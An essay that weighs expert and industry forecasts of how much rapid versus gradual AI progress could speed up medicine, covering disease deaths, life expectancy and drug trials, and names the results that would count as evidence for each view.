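About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from LEAP's survey of June 16 to July 7, 2026. The median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, which implies average declines of about 1.5% and 6% a year.

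Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in reducing these deaths in the near term, because they blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of them. Some thought AI might help more by reducing poverty. A fall in deaths could therefore be due to AI without showing that AI had sped up biology.

The median expert expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and to 95 with rapid progress. Americans gained about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, so a gain of 16 years over the next 77 would be only 1.2 times as fast. Even with rapid AI progress, the typical expert on the panel doesn't expect anything like a tenfold acceleration in life expectancy gains. Further gains may be harder than past ones, since fewer people now die young.

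Surveys of the drug industry are vaguer. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* describes one by Endpoints Signal, in which 15% of people in the industry said AI was already doing transformative work in research and development. Three quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030. Nobody defined "transform", so those who expected it and those who didn't could both claim to have been right.

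Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites an industry survey which found that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. Even the gradual path would require a much larger increase than 10% unless success rates also improved.

The wording of a question can also change what a survey result means. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI progress in 2030, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. But a member could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still think those 23% would be wrong. The institute revised its wording after readers pointed out the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

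### Results that would embarrass each side

The strongest evidence against the rapid path would be a shortage of discoveries after AI had become as capable as Amodei expects. An example would be if the LEAP panel chose "rapid" in December 2030 but biologists were still adopting only two or three major techniques a year. Slow trials and cautious regulators could not explain that shortage, because new techniques don't need human trials. A Phase II success rate of about 30% across 60 drugs designed with the latest AI would be nearly as strong evidence, since it would mean AI still couldn't choose good targets.

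The strongest early evidence against gradual progress would be eight or more major techniques in a single year. A cell model that scored 0.9 on unfamiliar cells would also undermine Narasimhan's view that the gaps in biological knowledge will take a long time to fill. Later, the gradual view would be hard to defend if most drugs for new targets succeeded in Phase II, or if companies regularly went from a new target to an approved drug in three or four years without lowering the standard of proof.

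Both sides would be partly wrong if biologists gained ten major techniques a year while drugs still took eight years to develop.

Several results that will make headlines should do little to show whether progress is rapid or gradual. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), a decision on zasocitinib is expected in mid-March 2027. Approval might make it the first "AI-discovered" drug on the market, but supporters of both paths already expect AI to help design good molecules for known targets. They also expect shorter early discovery, more drug candidates and high Phase I success rates. The lack of a general cure for cancer in 2028 would not count against the rapid path either, since even Amodei's aggressive timeline doesn't promise the full list of cures before 2031.

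Rentosertib's Phase III result will be more informative because AI chose the drug's target, but it is still the result for only one drug. Suppose the drug has the industry's usual 55% chance of success on the gradual path and an 80% chance on the rapid path. Success would then favour the rapid path by only about 1.5 to 1, and failure would favour the gradual path by about 2.3 to 1.
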